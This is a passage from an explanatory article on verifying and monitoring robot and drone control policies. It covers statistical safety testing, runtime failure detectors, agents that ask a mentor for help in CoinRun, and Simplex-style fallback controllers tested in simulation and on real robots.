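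The researchers required 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A single test of fixed size would need 459 runs without a failure to establish this. A loop that tests many policies needs stricter tests to keep the same overall confidence, because each test is another chance for a bad policy to pass.

The experiments used a cart-pole and a drone with direct control of its four rotors. The baseline was the region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, assuming a linear model. The verified region was 6.14 times as large as this baseline for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the drone. These figures differ so much because the drone's state has twelve dimensions and the cart-pole's has four. In both cases, the verified region is about 57% longer per dimension on average.

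Four standard reinforcement learning methods, all trained with domain randomisation, failed the test. In the enlarged regions, they broke a safety limit in 7% to 20% of cart-pole scenarios and 15% to 54% of drone scenarios, although their average returns had levelled off in training. But the new method used far more computation. Its drone policy took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, while the standard methods took about 10 hours on one core.

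The real-world tests took place in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 metre cage, with and without a powerful fan. A version of the policy trained with noisy observations and actions followed the waypoints most accurately in both conditions. The linear controller failed with the fan on, despite its mathematical proof, because the proof covered only the linear model.

Statistical verification has the same limitation. Policies from the first stage of training also passed the test, in a smaller region, but both drone policies from that stage failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The 1% bound applies only to scenarios drawn from the declared distribution in the simulator used for the test. A larger region made transfer more likely in these experiments, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to a real drone.

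### Unfamiliar inputs and requests for help

Since no test covers everything, the company can also monitor each flight for signs of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector called FIPER that scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its policy is about what to do. It raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, a rule that predicted 91% of failures. Raising the alarm when either score exceeds its threshold is faster and catches more failures, but it also stops many runs that would have succeeded. The researchers recommend this either-score rule where a failure could injure someone.

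Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 1% of flights would fail, and the detector catches 91% of those but also stops 5% of the others, then over 10,000 flights it raises 91 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and misses nine failures.

A policy can be confidently wrong, so the failures that raise no alarm may include the worst ones. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, with an agent that had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. On 1,000 levels with the coin in random places, the agent asked a second, better-trained agent what to do next whenever its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty.

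Using any of the five measures to decide when to ask for help worked better than having no help, but asking at random moments worked better still. The agent rarely asked when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. A detector of unusual observations applied to the agent's internal features did about as well as random requests, and its alarms had no apparent connection with the coin.

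To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first, which received the screen image, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received the agent's internal features, asked more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges. This suggests that the features contain no usable information about the coin. If so, no detector that relies on them can recognise that the coin is in the wrong place. Similarly, a drone that has learned to fly to yellow pads may show no uncertainty as it lands in the neighbour's garden. In that case, FIPER's stricter rule would not raise an alarm either, because it requires uncertainty as well as unfamiliarity.

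Agents can learn when to ask for help. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018), an agent searching for objects in simulated homes could request directions. Learning when to ask raised its success rate by 24–28% compared with getting no help, and by 9–10% compared with asking at random.

A remote operator also needs time to answer. If the operator takes five seconds to understand the camera picture, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time. The operator can choose which garden to land in, because the drone can hover and wait, but an onboard system has to respond to a gust in an alley at once.

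### Fallback controllers

In a Simplex architecture, a simple controller with known limits stands by while a more capable but unverified one drives. The simple controller must take over while it can still bring the system back to safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled robot designed for tasks like delivering parcels along pavements. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its path.

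Before deployment, they calculate the set of positions and headings from which the fallback controller can return to the path without breaking the limit. This set depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculate one set Aₖ for each range of curvature. The robot then applies the following rule every 0.05 seconds:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command u.
2. A model predicts the robot's state x′ if it follows u for h steps.
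3. If x′ lies in Aₖ for every curvature the path may have during a recovery, the robot carries out u.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.
5. The unverified controller gets control back once xᵀPx ≤ αc, which means that the robot's current state x is safely inside a small region around the path.

Here P and c describe the shape and size of that region, and α adds a margin. The fallback controller has two versions, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one. The system may use either or switch between them.

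The researchers created faults, for instance by reversing the steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one step ahead was enough to ensure that the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. The table gives the results on circular paths in a more detailed simulator and on the real robot.

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Largest deviation, detailed simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Real fallback interventions | Real safety violations |
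|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

A rule that was safe in the model let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. The model assumes the robot reaches its commanded speed and turning rate instantly, but real motors respond late and wheels slip. The one-step rule therefore handed over control too late for the fallback controller to recover within the limit. Looking further ahead prevented this in the tests, but the researchers chose the longer horizon by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it. If the 70 interventions in the last row were independent, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 4%.

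Jäger and colleagues also used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver to drive the robot. In three runs on an urban track with a 12-step lookahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The fallback controller took over about once per run, for around a second. The checks took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a fallback controller to protect a robot while it learns. The controller takes over when the robot reaches a set fraction of any safety limit, which leaves a margin for delays. It updates its physical model from the latest sensor readings, steers the robot back toward safe conditions for a fixed period, and then returns control. The learning policy also trains on the fallback controller's actions. Within 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, a real four-legged robot could walk safely without the fallback controller.

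On simulated rough ground with patches of ice, the combined system reached all four waypoints in 45 seconds, while the fallback controller alone took 56. One rival fallback system fell and another had a collision. Mao and colleagues report only one outcome per system, so this is weak evidence for a general ranking. Their safety proof requires the error in the physical model to stay below a known limit. They add a mechanism that estimates the error during operation and tries to compensate when it grows too large, but on a sudden patch of ice it must also do so before the robot falls.
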